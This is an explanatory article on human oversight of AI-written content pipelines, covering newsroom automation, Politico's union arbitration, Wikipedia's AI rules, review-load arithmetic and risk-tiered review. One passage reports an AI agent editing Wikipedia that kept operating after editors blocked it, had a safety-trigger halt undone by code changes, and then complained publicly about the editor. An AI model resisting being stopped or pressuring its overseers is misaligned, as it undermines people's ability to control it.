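# Human oversight of automated content pipelines

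## What an automated content pipeline is and where people stand in it

An automated content pipeline is a chain of software steps, most of them run by AI models, that turns sources into finished text. News sites, encyclopedias, research groups and companies use such pipelines to write articles, entries, literature reviews and reports. AI developers use them to write text for training further models. A person may read every item before it is used, a few items, or none. The people who run and study these pipelines disagree about how much reading is needed. The disagreement has sharpened because producing another article now costs almost nothing, but reading it carefully takes about as long as it ever did.

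### From templates to agents

Automated writing is much older than the models that now do most of it. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Guide to Automated Journalism* (2016) traces it back almost half a century to weather forecasting, where one early program turned the output of forecasting models into sentences using about eighty stock phrases. Newsrooms took notice in July 2014, when the Associated Press (AP), the American news agency, began to automate its reports on company earnings. Editors decided in advance which figures mattered, how big a gap between profits and forecasts counted as large, and which words would describe it. A program called Wordsmith then filled in the numbers. Output rose tenfold, to more than 3,000 stories a quarter, according to the agency's own account, White's *Automated earnings stories multiply*.

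Beaujon (2014) reported for the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, that people checked every story at first. A year later, according to Nieman Reports' *Automation in the Newsroom*, most stories went out without an editor reading them. AP managing editor Lou Ferrara told CJR that the share of stories with errors had fallen from about seven percent to about one. That is the agency's own estimate, and the editor in charge of corrections declined to give Nieman Reports exact figures. Even if the estimate is right, the number of stories with errors rose from about 21 a quarter (seven percent of 300) to about 30 (one percent of 3,000), because AP was publishing ten times as many stories.

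One of the incorrect stories was about Netflix. In July 2015 the company split each of its shares into seven, but the data feed omitted the split, so Wordsmith reported that the share price had fallen 71 percent. Adjusted for the split, the price had more than doubled that year. A share that doubles and then splits seven ways trades at two sevenths of its old price, or about 71 percent lower. Nobody had built in a warning for such an unusual figure. AP corrected the story, but uncorrected copies stayed online at outlets that had already published it.

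A template program is convenient to supervise because it produces only what its rules allow. When an editor finds a mistake, a developer can change the rule to prevent it from recurring. Language models, which compose text from patterns learned in training, can write about almost anything, but they can also misstate a fact that the source had right, and developers have no single rule to fix. Some newsrooms therefore use them only for narrow tasks. The Cleveland Plain Dealer and its website set up an "AI rewrite desk" in January 2026 to turn reporters' material into articles, which a newly hired editor fact-checks, according to CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026).

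AI agents, which plan and carry out many steps without a person directing each one, took over more of the pipeline. *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (Kahn, 2026) cites a database of about 30 news outlets built around agents. One, the American site RuntimeWire, published a story about rogue OpenAI agents three hours before Wired did. Its founder, Ryan Merket, had given the system a transcript from a security conference, and the first version was online about six minutes later.

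### The stages of a pipeline

Every pipeline begins with a choice of topic. A person can choose story by story, as Merket did with the transcript, or write a rule for software to apply, which can exclude a whole class of stories without the person seeing any of them. At Redazione Zero, an Italian general-news site, two agents built on models from different companies gather the day's news separately, and the system picks stories under a published charter. The publisher, Emilio Salmeri, wrote limits into that charter that ban all crime and court reporting, medical advice and dosages.

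Next the pipeline gathers sources. A person can decide which sources to accept and check the originals to see whether they support what the software extracted. The New York Times limits its agents to this stage. They search large document collections, including about 3 million pages of files on Jeffrey Epstein, and reporters do the writing. *New York Times folds newsroom AI agents into one tool* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the Times tells its reporters to treat the output as fallible and go back to the documents, and that many leads failed this check. If those leads had gone straight to a drafting model, some would presumably have become articles.

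People influence drafting mainly through the notes, outlines, and instructions about length and tone that they provide. In Cleveland, a reporter gathers the facts and sees the draft again before publication, after an editor has reviewed it (Business Report, 2026). This second look is important because someone who attended the council meeting can spot a wrong vote count at a glance, while an editor who was not there has to look it up.

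The next step is checking, which may also be automated. The European publisher Mediahuis is testing a chain in which one agent scans feeds from parliament, another drafts, and others handle fact-checking and legal review, according to Aspen Digital; a human editor makes the final decision. Redazione Zero leaves all checking to AI reviewers, which are AI models that check text written by AI models and can block an article. People still have to decide which claims need checking, how much doubt should stop a text, and who may overrule the software.

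Most people picture the human at the publishing stage. A checkpoint is a point where the pipeline stops until a person approves or corrects the text, and a sign-off is the recorded approval of someone with authority to reject it. Markovitz and Hall write in *How we use AI on Forum Stories* that each piece on the World Economic Forum's Forum Stories site has a human author who is accountable for it, an editor, and a senior editor who takes responsibility for publication.

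A checkpoint can also be a single click. Quakebot, a program at the Los Angeles Times, drafted a story whenever the US Geological Survey issued an earthquake alert and left it for a staff member to review and release. In May 2015 the Survey mistook signals from quakes in Japan and Alaska for three quakes in California, with magnitudes from 4.8 to 5.5. Quakebot drafted three stories, and the newspaper published all of them. Quakes of that size would have done visible damage, but nobody had felt anything, and the Survey's own count of tweets mentioning earthquakes was zero per minute. CJR concludes that the editor trusted the algorithm, which psychologists call automation bias.

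Revision is the last stage, and pipeline designers easily forget it. Someone must decide which complaints have merit, what to correct, and whether to tell readers. Redazione Zero promises an answer within 48 hours to readers who challenge an article, and Salmeri personally rules on corrections and withdrawals. This account comes from *AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), a summary that an AI model drafted and Abu-Fadel edited. The site has published four corrections, one involving a misinterpreted fact-check. A self-updating pipeline goes further and revises its own published text without a person starting or approving each change. The best-known example is Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI.

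### Three kinds of oversight, often in one pipeline

In item-by-item review, a person examines each text before it is published or used. Under high-level supervision, people set the rules, watch overall figures and read some of the output, but do not approve each text. Under full automation, nobody routinely reads the output once the pipeline is running.

The common names for the first two are "human in the loop" and "human on the loop", and both are imprecise. An expert group appointed by the European Commission defined "human in the loop" in 2019 as "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system", as quoted in the law firm Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. This definition requires that a person be able to intervene, but not that anyone examine each decision. An editor who never presses her stop button would satisfy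 it, and so would the editor who released the three earthquake reports.

Real outlets can be hard to classify, and RuntimeWire is an example. According to its ethics page, quoted in Gizmodo's *An AI-Powered News Site Scooped Human Journalists. Now What?*, the pipeline "starts and ends with people", and Merket has written that a human editor makes the final call. Yet Merket also told Kahn that the job includes deciding what the system can publish automatically. By the site's own count, reported in Ingram's *A replay of the "are bloggers journalists?" debate but with AI*, it wrote 71,796 stories in 11 weeks and published 1,627, or roughly 930 drafts and 21 published stories a day. One editor could read the 21 published stories, but nobody on a small staff reads 930 drafts a day, so software must do most of the rejecting.

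Many pipelines deliberately combine different levels of human involvement. AP reporters always added their own reporting to the earnings stories of 80 companies, editors reviewed those of another 220, and most stories about the remaining 3,000 or so companies were published without anyone reading them first. Tucson Daily Brief, in Arizona, publishes routine aggregated items automatically, while its founder edits and fact-checks every town hall draft. By contrast, the editor-in-chief of Montreal's *Journal Métro*, its only human hire, verifies every draft.

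Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, sets out a formal procedure for such sorting, though for computer code in banks rather than prose. A fixed rule classifies each task by four properties: whether it touches a function that regulators want people to oversee, how close it is to customers, whether the bank can undo it, and how sensitive the data are. The riskiest tasks need a person's approval before the AI starts and again before release. Tasks that affect customers need approval only at release, and internal ones run automatically under monitoring. If the classification is uncertain, the task goes to the strictest level. Kang estimates that the scheme would keep 84 to 97 percent of the speed of unsupervised AI coding, but the estimate comes from a model with assumed inputs, not from a trial at a bank.

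The same scheme would carry over to text fairly easily, with a story about a named suspect in the top tier and tomorrow's weather in the bottom one. Kang concedes that a task with wrong but confident labels can land in the wrong tier, and the same could happen with text. The sorting rule may be the most consequential human decision in a mixed pipeline, because no one reviews a libel filed under "routine".

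### Bainbridge's irony

Engineers have long studied the difficulty of supervising a machine that is mostly right. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which discusses chemical plants and flight decks, describes how designers who consider human operators unreliable automate whatever they can, leaving the operators to monitor the system and step in when it fails. But vigilance experiments had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making the operator keep a log does not help much either, because people can "write down numbers without noticing what they are", just as they can press a sign-off button without checking what they are approving.

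Bainbridge also argued that operators who only monitor lose the skills they would need in an emergency, and worried that the automated plants of the day were relying on the experience of people who had once run them by hand. AP is in much the same position. Philana Patterson, who helped set Wordsmith's rules, had written thousands of earnings stories, but whoever takes over the job in a newsroom that no longer writes them will lack that experience.

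The analogy is imperfect because a plant operator may have only seconds to react, whereas an article can wait while the reviewer looks something up. Reading is also more active than watching a dial. But failures are rare in both settings. As a pipeline improves, reviewers go longer without finding a problem and have less reason to look hard at the next text.

### A publisher with 2,000 articles a day

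Suppose a publisher's pipeline produces 2,000 articles a day, made up of reports on company results and council meetings, summaries of new research, and product guides. Suppose also that a proper review takes 15 minutes per article and that one article in fifty contains an error worth correcting. These numbers are assumptions, chosen for easy arithmetic.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on the limits of human review, supplies the relevant inequality. If V is the number of items per period, L the reviewer time that each needs, and C the reviewer time available, then real review is possible only if

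V × L ≤ C.

The left side is the review load, which for the publisher is 2,000 × 15 minutes, or 500 hours a day. If a reviewer can read with full attention for five hours a day, the publisher needs 100 reviewers. Each reads 20 articles a day and encounters an error about once every two and a half days, which illustrates Bainbridge's problem. With ten reviewers, C is 50 hours. They can read 200 articles properly and leave 1,800 unread, or they can spend a minute and a half on each of the 2,000, which lets the publisher say that a person reviewed everything.

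If output grows 30 percent a year, Naito calculates, doubling the reviewing staff delays overload by only 2.6 years. That calculation concerns places such as patent offices and scientific journals, where outsiders decide how many submissions arrive, whereas a publisher decides how much it produces. It could produce 200 articles a day and have staff read them all, so anyone who defends the other 1,800 has to argue that they are worth publishing even though no one has read them.

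The volume is much larger when the text is written to train AI models. Developers have models write explanations, worked problems, conversations and reworded web pages, often by the million, and use them to train another model. A person who spent one minute on each document and worked 2,000 hours a year would need more than eight years to read a million of them. Hardly anyone sees this text, but its errors can still reach people through the answers of the model trained on it. Correlated errors, which occur together because they share a cause, are the main danger. If one model wrote all the documents, it may have made the same mistake in thousands of them, and models learn through repetition. Correcting the documents later does not change a model that has already been trained on them.

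Developers have some advantages over publishers. Software can check the answers to many mathematics problems or run code, and developers can test the trained model as a whole, though those tests find only the faults that somebody thought to test for. The stages are the same as in a newsroom, except that developers add material to a training set instead of publishing it, and somebody still has to decide how much of it to read.

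### Four positions

There are four competing answers to the publisher's problem. The first is that a person should read and sign off every article, and that a publisher that cannot manage this should publish less. The second is that people do more good by supervising the process and checking an audit sample, a set of finished articles from which they estimate the error rate across all articles. The third is that AI reviewers should do the reading, because they can go through all 2,000 articles and do not tire. The fourth is that the institution should answer for whatever it publishes, and that it is wrong to blame an individual reviewer because signing off an article does not mean having control over it.

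Most working pipelines combine these positions in some way. Their advocates disagree on four points. The first is the catch rate, the share of existing errors that a reviewer finds. If it is low, spending 500 hours a day on review accomplishes little. The second is how much a sample can show, since a careful reading of 200 articles may reveal how often the pipeline errs but not which of the other 1,800 libels someone. The third is how to oversee pipelines that revise themselves, because a sign-off given on Monday may not cover the text that readers see on Thursday. The fourth is who is legally responsible when an article does harm and no person had read it before publication.

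## The case for a person reviewing every item

If a person had to review every article, the publisher with 2,000 articles a day and ten reviewers would publish only 200 of them. Most of the other 1,800 may be fine, but defenders of this rule doubt that a publisher can tell which ones without reading them.

### Mistakes that read well

Writers who don't understand something tend to be vague or clumsy about it, which usually warns an editor to slow down. Language models, however, write false sentences as smoothly as true ones. Wikipedia's information page on large language models gives the example of the "greater-toothed pademelon", an animal made up by Wikipedia's volunteer editors. When a user remarked that it lives in wildlife preserves in Queensland, Google's Gemini agreed and added that the animals are shy and nocturnal but that a visitor might see their tracks. The details came from a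 museum's article about a real species of pademelon.

The editors also warn against spot checks, because someone who looks up a few claims and finds no problem will tend to trust the rest. Suppose three of an article's 30 claims are false. An editor who checks three claims at random will miss every false one about 72 percent of the time. Checking five only lowers that to 57 percent.

Looking for invented references does not help much either. Wiki Education, a nonprofit that runs Wikipedia editing programs, put all 3,078 new articles from its programs since 2022 through an AI detector. According to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, the detector flagged 178. Few of these had made-up citations, according to a summary on the blog hapticpaper (2026). The more dangerous problem was plausible sentences citing real sources that did not support them. A reviewer can confirm in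 seconds that a cited paper exists, but has to read it to find out whether it supports the sentence, so 15 minutes is a reasonable guess for a proper review of one article.

A quick read for sense can miss even simpler errors. In February 2026 the Baltimore Sun printed several AI-generated stories that had supposedly been reviewed, and one of them twice called the sitting president "former President Donald Trump". The newspaper's union asked how thorough that "review" was (Baltimore Brew, 2026). Someone who favors item-by-item review would say the Sun should have reviewed the stories properly, though a sceptic would reply that this is how busy newsrooms review stories.

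### Who bears the harm

At one error in fifty, the publisher makes 40 mistakes a day. If one of those mistakes is a false accusation of a crime, the accused person is harmed even if the publisher's managers consider the error rate good. That person never agreed to the risk and gains nothing from the cheaper articles. This is the main reason a low error rate does not satisfy people who want someone to read every article.

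Errors remain a risk even when software performs a narrow task. McClatchy, an American newspaper chain, uses an AI tool to rewrite its reporters' stories for different audiences, and tells its journalists that the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts". Columbia Journalism Review reports that the Sacramento Bee used the tool on a story about sexual assault allegations against a named politician, and the published version contained an error.

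By the time a published error is corrected, it has already misled readers. Bloomberg began adding AI-generated summaries to its articles in January 2025, and by the end of March The Washington Times (2025) found at least 20 that Bloomberg had removed after publication. Readers who had already seen them would have had to come back to learn of the mistake. Other sites may also have copied the text by then, as happened with the AP's story about Netflix.

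### Someone who can be asked why

A sign-off also settles in advance who has to explain a mistake. In 2024 the Cody Enterprise, a newspaper in Wyoming, printed made-up quotes because a reporter new to journalism had used AI to write stories. The editor, Chris Bacon, wrote "It was my job" (Fortune, 2024), and did not blame the software or the reporter. Bacon had missed the false quotes in his review, but readers got an apology from someone who could change how the newspaper worked.

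It is harder to tell who is responsible for a text when several organizations handle it and none of them clearly approves it. In 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer both carried "Heat Index", a syndicated supplement partly written with AI. It quoted a Cornell food anthropologist who does not appear to exist. According to *At Least Two Newspapers Syndicated AI Garbage* (2025), the supplement should have gone through a writer, editors at the syndicator and staff at both newspapers. A Sun-Times spokesman said its newsroom had neither created nor approved the content. Presumably each group assumed another had checked it.

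Putting a person's name on an article does not provide human oversight unless that person has read the text. Kaitlin Durbin, a reporter for the Cleveland Plain Dealer, found her byline on a story that the paper's website had published during her honeymoon. "I did not write or review a word of it," she posted, according to Press Gazette. The site later replaced her name with that of its "Express Desk", which uses AI tools.

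Lawmakers have acted on the idea that AI text is more acceptable when a responsible person has read it. A New York bill would require human review of AI-written news, and the European Union's AI Act waives a labelling duty for text that a person has reviewed and taken editorial responsibility for.

### The dispute at Politico

Journalists at Politico, the American political news company, got a right to human oversight written into their union contract in 2024. The contract requires management to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that materially affect people's jobs or could lead to layoffs. Any AI Politico uses in newsgathering must also meet the company's ethical standards and have human oversight.

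That August, during the Democratic National Convention, AI-generated "Live Summaries" appeared at the top of Politico's homepage. Futurism reports that staff had about an hour's warning. The summaries contained invented quotes, misspelled names and the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's style rules forbid. Someone then took the errors down without publishing a correction. Techdirt's *Politico’s Rushed Adoption Of Half-Cooked ‘AI’ Continues To Go Terribly* reports that management used the tool again for the vice-presidential debate, where it repeated JD Vance's words about "illegal immigrants", another term Politico's writers may not use.

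In March 2025, Politico released a second product, Report-Builder, developed with the company Capitol AI. Paying subscribers could use it to order a policy report of about 500 words, with a headline and citations to Politico's journalism. No editor saw the reports. Some treated Roe v. Wade, the abortion ruling that the Supreme Court overturned in 2022, as still in force, and others made up lobbying causes for groups that do not exist. PEN Guild (2025), the journalists' union, complained about these errors when the case went to a hearing that July.

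Asked at the hearing about some of the faulty reports, Joe Schatz, Politico's deputy editor-in-chief, said he would not publish them as articles because the information in them "does not reflect reality". But he argued that editorial standards did not apply to Report-Builder because it sat "outside the newsroom", since product staff and engineers had built it and editorial workers did not review its output. *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn't be held to editorial standards* (Roush, 2025) relays this testimony from Nieman Lab. The argument is strange, because it would let a publisher escape its own standards by having nobody read the text. Subscribers had no reason to distinguish the reports from the newsroom's work, since the reports carried Politico's brand.

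The arbitrator ruled for the union on 26 November 2025. According to PEN Guild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the arbitrator found that both products went out without human editing and contained errors, and that management had given neither the notice nor the opportunity to bargain that the contract required. The arbitrator wrote that AI was "the clear winner" if a company wanted speed at the expense of accuracy and accountability, but that AI "as used in these instances" could not yet rival human work if accuracy and accountability were the baseline. Ponsford's *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* (2025) reports that Politico's chief executive and its global editor-in-chief told staff they respected the decision but that the company had to "adapt quickly".

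Months of negotiation over a remedy ended in May 2026, when Politico agreed to close Report-Builder and not bring back Live Summaries. The union, PEN Guild, announced the agreement in *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*.

Most of this account comes from the winning side, and the award enforced a contract. Nobody measured how often the tools were wrong, or whether reviewed versions would have been much better. Still, Politico's remedy was to give up both products instead of assigning editors to them. Review would have spoiled much of their appeal. The live summaries were useful only if they were fast, and MediaPost describes them as changing so quickly that editors could barely keep up. Subscribers who order reports expect them at once, and an editor would have to check each report for a single reader.

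### What a check costs

The obvious objection to having a person review every item is cost. In *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, Christoph Trattner (2026) tries to find out how large that cost is. Trattner directs a media research center at the University of Bergen. He discloses that two of the three news organizations he consulted help fund the center, and that he is preparing a grant application with the third.

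VG, Norway's largest newspaper, publishes about 200 new articles a day. An AI model suggests a headline, search terms and similar small items for each, and a second model screens the suggestions. In October 2026, the second model rejected about one in six suggestions across all the newsrooms that use the system. A journalist then checks the rest, and in some newsrooms an editor does too. People at VG therefore check AI output for about 200 articles a day, but these small items take much less time to check than an article.

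Trattner's timings come from a different newspaper, Bergens Tidende, whose reporters publish 15 to 20 stories of their own a day. The newspaper does not let AI write them, but a model produces a short version of each finished story. Nobody has timed how long these versions take to check or to write by hand, but Jan Stian Vold, the newspaper's development editor, estimates that the reporter needs between a few seconds and two minutes to check one, and that an editor then spends another minute or two on it. Writing one by hand takes a reporter three to five minutes. Vold thinks about one in ten needs a fix, usually for clumsy grammar or a missing main point, and "almost never" for an invented fact.

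If an editor would also have checked a story written by a reporter, the tool saves the reporter one to five minutes per story. At 15 to 20 stories a day, the whole newsroom saves 15 to 100 minutes. This is a modest saving, but an editor still checks every story.

Trattner's explanation is that the check is quick for the person who did the work. The reporter already knows what the story says and can see at once whether the summary gets it wrong. Office workers often have to check documents on subjects they have not worked on, and they report that this takes much longer. In a survey of 1,150 American employees that Trattner cites, each piece of AI-generated work that looked finished but was not took almost two hours to deal with. These are the employees' own estimates and concern longer documents, so they are only loosely comparable to the time needed to check a newspaper summary.

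Even short summaries can contain errors. When The Daily Beast, an American news site, tried using AI to write its 150-word news summaries, called "cheats", an error got through despite the guardrails, according to Arana (2026) in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*.

The checks in the Norwegian result take three minutes only because somebody has already done the reporting, which is not the case for the publisher with 2,000 articles a day. Cutting each check from 15 minutes to three would reduce its review load from 500 hours a day to 100, which 20 reviewers could manage. But to have a reporter behind every article, the publisher would need the reporting staff of at least a hundred newspapers like Bergens Tidende. An automated pipeline is cheap largely because it does without those reporters, so whoever reviews its articles has to check them from scratch.

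Defenders of item-by-item review also argue that skipping the check often just passes the work to someone else. Wiki Education's staff spent a lot of time on the flagged articles, moving some out of the encyclopedia, cutting others down to a few lines and recommending the worst for deletion. Software projects face the same problem. LLVM, which develops widely used tools for building programs, drafted a policy that requires contributors to read all AI-generated code or text themselves before asking anyone else to review it, and holds them fully accountable for it. The policy describes maintainers' time as scarce.

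This argument is more convincing when the audience is larger. If an article has 900 readers, a fifteen-minute review takes one second per reader, which is surely less time than each would spend checking it themselves. For a product guide that only five people will open, the same review takes three minutes per reader. That is hard to justify unless a mistake in the guide could hurt someone, and a publisher that insists on reviewing everything will probably not produce the guide at all.

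### Why Wikipedia went further

English Wikipedia's volunteers have gradually tightened their rules and no longer accept most AI-generated text, even from someone who has reviewed it. In August 2025 they allowed administrators to delete obviously AI-generated, unreviewed articles without the usual week of discussion. heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy* explains that one ground for deletion was a leftover phrase such as "Here is your article about…", which suggested that the contributor had not proofread the text. Under a guideline of 24 November 2025, quoted in Willison (2025), editors should not use language models to generate new articles from scratch. The guideline did not cover additions to existing articles.

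In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began writing and editing articles, mostly about AI safety and long-term forecasting. Volunteers who check new articles recognized the style and flagged the account on 6 March. The account then identified itself as an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude model, and its user page gained a promise to "take responsibility for verifying the accuracy and sourcing" of everything it added. Editors blocked it under existing rules.

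The promise shows that a statement of responsibility is worth little when no identifiable person stands behind it. The agent named its supposed operator, but as The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* points out, editors could not be sure the name was right, and Wikipedia has strict rules against revealing people's identities. One editor stopped the agent with a string of characters that triggers a safety feature in Claude, but the string failed a few days later, apparently because the operator had changed the code. The agent went on to post a complaint about the editor's conduct and write blog posts about the affair. Its creator later told Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026) that they were surprised at "how upset some people got".

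Wikipedia editors accepted a stricter guideline on 20 March, by 40 votes to 2 according to Information Age. The guideline prohibits using large language models "to generate or rewrite article content", in new or existing articles. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed it, told Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, that an AI agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day" and do more damage than any human editor, even one using a language model.

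Wikipedia's ban on AI-generated content makes two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing and may adopt some of them after human review, as long as the model adds no content. By the following week, the wording had narrowed from "refinements" to "basic copyedits", as reproduced in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026). Wikipedia's information page interprets this as spelling, punctuation, simple formatting and the occasional overlong sentence. Under a separate guideline, editors may also use a model to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia. They must know the other language well enough to confirm that the translation is right and must check the original article's sources, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. In both cases, much as at Bergens Tidende, the model works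 on an existing text and the reviewer can judge the result.

Wikipedia does not let people add AI-generated text just because they have checked it. In the discussion before the vote, an editor called NicheSports wrote that "almost no one" reviews such text well enough to know that it complies with Wikipedia's content policies, "but most think that they do". The quotation comes from The Slop, a news site whose articles are AI-generated. If NicheSports is right, an editor can say "I checked it" in good faith and be wrong, so other volunteers cannot rely on that assurance. This is a serious problem for item-by-item review in general, since a sign-off is little more than a formal way of saying "I checked it". However, NicheSports's claim is one editor's impression, and experiments that measure catch rates are better evidence.

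One weakness of a ban is that people can lie. GreenLipstickLesbian, who opposed the guideline, argued that it gives editors a reason to hide their use of AI. Under the guideline, writing style alone is not enough evidence to punish someone, because some people write like language models. An editor who doesn't disclose using AI and removes the obvious signs may therefore escape notice, whether or not the text is accurate.

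Wikipedia's later guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content lets volunteers undo some edits without reviewing them. It applies to people with a history of AI use who have been blocked for it, have become inactive, or have admitted it and agreed to a clean-up. If none of these is true, other editors must agree that removal is appropriate. The edits must also match the timing and pattern of edits that were very likely AI-generated. If the person wrote nearly all of an article, volunteers may nominate the whole article for deletion, and an administrator deletes it after five days if nobody has objected and the conditions hold.

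In most pipelines, text stays online when there are too few reviewers to read it, but here it is removed. Some accurate work will be lost as a result. Any editor can restore it, but must take responsibility for it by checking all of the text and its sources and fixing whatever is wrong or unsupported.

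## The case for supervising the process and checking samples

Wikipedia's volunteers cope with a shortage of reviewers by accepting less text. A publisher that wants to keep all 2,000 of its daily articles has to hire more reviewers or leave some articles unread. Defenders of high-level supervision would leave most of them unread, choose carefully which ones to review, and use the time saved to find out why the pipeline makes mistakes.

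### How many reviewers the publisher needs

Under Naito's condition, V × L ≤ C, the publisher needed 100 reviewers, assuming 15 minutes per article and five hours of careful reading a day. If ten minutes is enough and reviewers can read carefully for seven hours, 2,000 articles take 333 hours a day, or about 48 reviewers. At one minute per article, the load falls to 33 hours and five reviewers are enough, so whoever pays the reviewers will be tempted to allow only one minute.

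Shorter reviews tend to be less strict. Naito cites a study of American patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. After a promotion, examiners search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less valid on average.

Hiring does not solve the problem for long. At 30 percent growth a year, the load doubles every 2.6 years (ln 2 / ln 1.3), so a publisher that went from 48 reviewers to 96 would soon need 192. More accurate models may not help either. In one of Naito's examples, AI triples the number of applications an agency receives and better screening halves its error rate, but harmful approvals still rise by 50 percent.

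The same formula applies to reductions in load. At 30 percent annual growth, the load returns to its original level 11.4 years after a permanent cut of 95 percent. Reading one article in 20 is a cut of that size, so a sample that grows with output will eventually be too large for a fixed staff. A supervisor who reads 120 articles a day, however many the pipeline writes, avoids this problem. Fixing the sample size sacrifices little accuracy, because how well a sample estimates the error rate depends mostly on how many articles it contains.

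Naito concludes instead that institutions should cap intake. They would fix the hours reviewers spend, admit only as much work as fits, and make the rest wait. For the publisher, this would mean fewer articles, which defenders of item-by-item review also want. But Naito has in mind institutions such as patent offices and courts, where a mistake can do severe harm, whereas many of the publisher's articles could be wrong without hurting anyone much.

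Naito also calls the inequality an "uncalibrated hypothesis" and has not fitted it to any institution's records. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but nobody knows how many minutes a review must last to be worth doing. Depending on the answer, the publisher would need anywhere from five to 100 people.

### Matching review to risk

Reviewers who cannot read everything properly can at least read the articles in which a mistake would do the most damage. Kang's scheme for AI-written code in banks is a detailed example of how to sort work for review. It has three levels of oversight, and its software applies a series of tests in a fixed order. Code that touches a function regulators want people to oversee, such as loan approval, goes to the strictest level. Next, code that customers use directly goes to the middle level, as does code that affects them indirectly if it handles personal data or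 has effects the bank could not undo. The software then sends tasks it labelled with low confidence to the strictest level. Finally, it checks for indirect links to regulated functions, and whatever is left runs without a person's approval.

The order of the tests matters. Kang's stated principle is that doubt always moves a task to a higher level. But if a task faces customers directly and the software cannot determine with confidence whether it affects loan approval, the customer test puts it in the middle level before the confidence test can move it higher. A publisher copying the scheme should test for doubt first.

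Kang's estimate that the bank would keep about 91 percent of its speed depends heavily on how much of the work is harmless. Kang assumes that 70 percent of tasks fall in the lowest level and run at 98 percent of full speed, 20 percent in the middle level at 85 percent, and 10 percent in the strictest at 55 percent. If 40 percent of tasks needed the strictest level and the rest were split evenly between the other two levels, the figure would drop to 77 percent.

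For the publisher, a similar scheme might look like this. The numbers are again invented.

| Kind of article | Articles a day | What reviewers do | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accusations against named people; medical and safety advice | 150 | Read every one for 20 minutes before publication | 50 |
| Council reports, research summaries, product guides | 600 | Read a sample of 90 for ten minutes each | 15 |
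| Company results and other routine items with unremarkable figures | 1,250 | Read a sample of 30 for ten minutes each | 5 |

The total is 70 hours, or ten reviewers working seven hours each. The first group stops at a checkpoint, the second gets a fairly heavy audit sample, and nearly all of the third passes with only automatic checks. An automatic check could hold back any company report in which a share price fell by more than half. It would have held back the AP's story about Netflix and every other story with the same fault.

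This approach leaves 1,730 articles a day to be published unread. If one article in fifty has an error of any kind, about 35 of those will contain one. Supervisors accept this because they expect those errors to be the less harmful ones, and because a reviewer who finds an error in a sample can look for its cause. Suppose the pipeline confuses financial years with calendar years. Forty-eight reviewers reading every article would correct the dates one by one, and unless they compared notes, the pipeline would make the same mistake the next day. One reviewer who recognizes the pattern can have a developer change the source or add a check, which may prevent dozens of errors. I think this is the strongest argument for supervising the process, although it is weaker for language models than it was for AP's templates, because changing a model's instructions does not guarantee a different result.

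The sorting is the weak point. A council report can mention that a named official took bribes, and a product guide can recommend a dangerous dose. The rule therefore has to sort articles by content instead of by template, so software has to scan all 2,000 and detect accusations. Reviewers who sample the routine group should check that each article belongs there and is accurate.

Kang also sets rules for moving a type of work between levels. It moves down after at least 20 clean releases in a row, with no anomalies, a rejection rate below five percent and approval from compliance staff. A single anomaly moves it up at once. The asymmetry is sensible, but 20 is a small number. If one article in fifty had an error, a run of 20 would still be free of errors about two times in three.

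AI-run newsrooms already use cruder versions of this idea. Redazione Zero has nobody to review content, so it bans most material that would need human review. Its charter also forbids making minors identifiable. Its publisher, Emilio Salmeri, told Kahn that "the hardest rules of the charter sit exactly where my responsibility is greatest".

Daily News, a platform for AI-written local papers that opened in October 2026, lets each paper's editor make as many or as few decisions as they like. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Automating Local News*, 34 of the platform's 45 papers have a human editor, and the other 11 carry a notice that they have no local editor yet. One editor runs the papers for San Jose, San Francisco and Oakland in four to six hours a day. How closely a story is checked therefore depends on who applied to edit that town's paper, and hardly at all on the harm the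 story could do to the people in it. After publication, the company's AI scores each article on newsworthiness, sources cited and political leaning, but an article could score well on all three and still misreport its sources.

### Checkpoints in research pipelines

Research syntheses suit this kind of supervision better than news does because the work divides into stages that researchers already document. In a systematic review, researchers gather all the studies on a question under fixed rules, and in a meta-analysis they combine the studies' numbers. Doing both by hand takes about 1,100 person-hours, according to figures cited in *meta-pipe* (Lin and Yeh, 2026), which describes a ten-stage medical review pipeline built on Anthropic's Claude models.

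The pipeline stops at five points for a person to make a decision. The person defines the question and the criteria for including studies, settles disagreements about which studies qualify, and chooses the type of analysis. Later the person judges the quality of the evidence and interprets what it means for patients. People make the choices that need medical knowledge and that everything else depends on, but nobody has to check every extracted number.

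Lin and Yeh are not entirely consistent about the fifth checkpoint. Their table of stages replaces it with a review of flagged items during data extraction, and lists no human decision at the manuscript-writing stage or the final quality check. If the table is right, the pipeline can produce a finished paper without anyone approving the text. The writing stage does include one safeguard that is a good example of process control. The software copies results directly from the statistical output into the manuscript, so the language model cannot make them up.

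At the screening checkpoint, the same model reads each title and abstract twice, with some randomness in its answers, and a person settles any disagreements between the two readings. If the model misinterprets a study in the same way both times, the person never sees it. Lin and Yeh acknowledge that this procedure measures how consistent the model's decisions are, not whether they are right. During extraction, the model's confidence scores help determine which items need attention, but those scores are uncalibrated, so nobody knows how often an answer scored as 90 percent certain is correct. Both checkpoints work only when the software produces some sign that it may be wrong.

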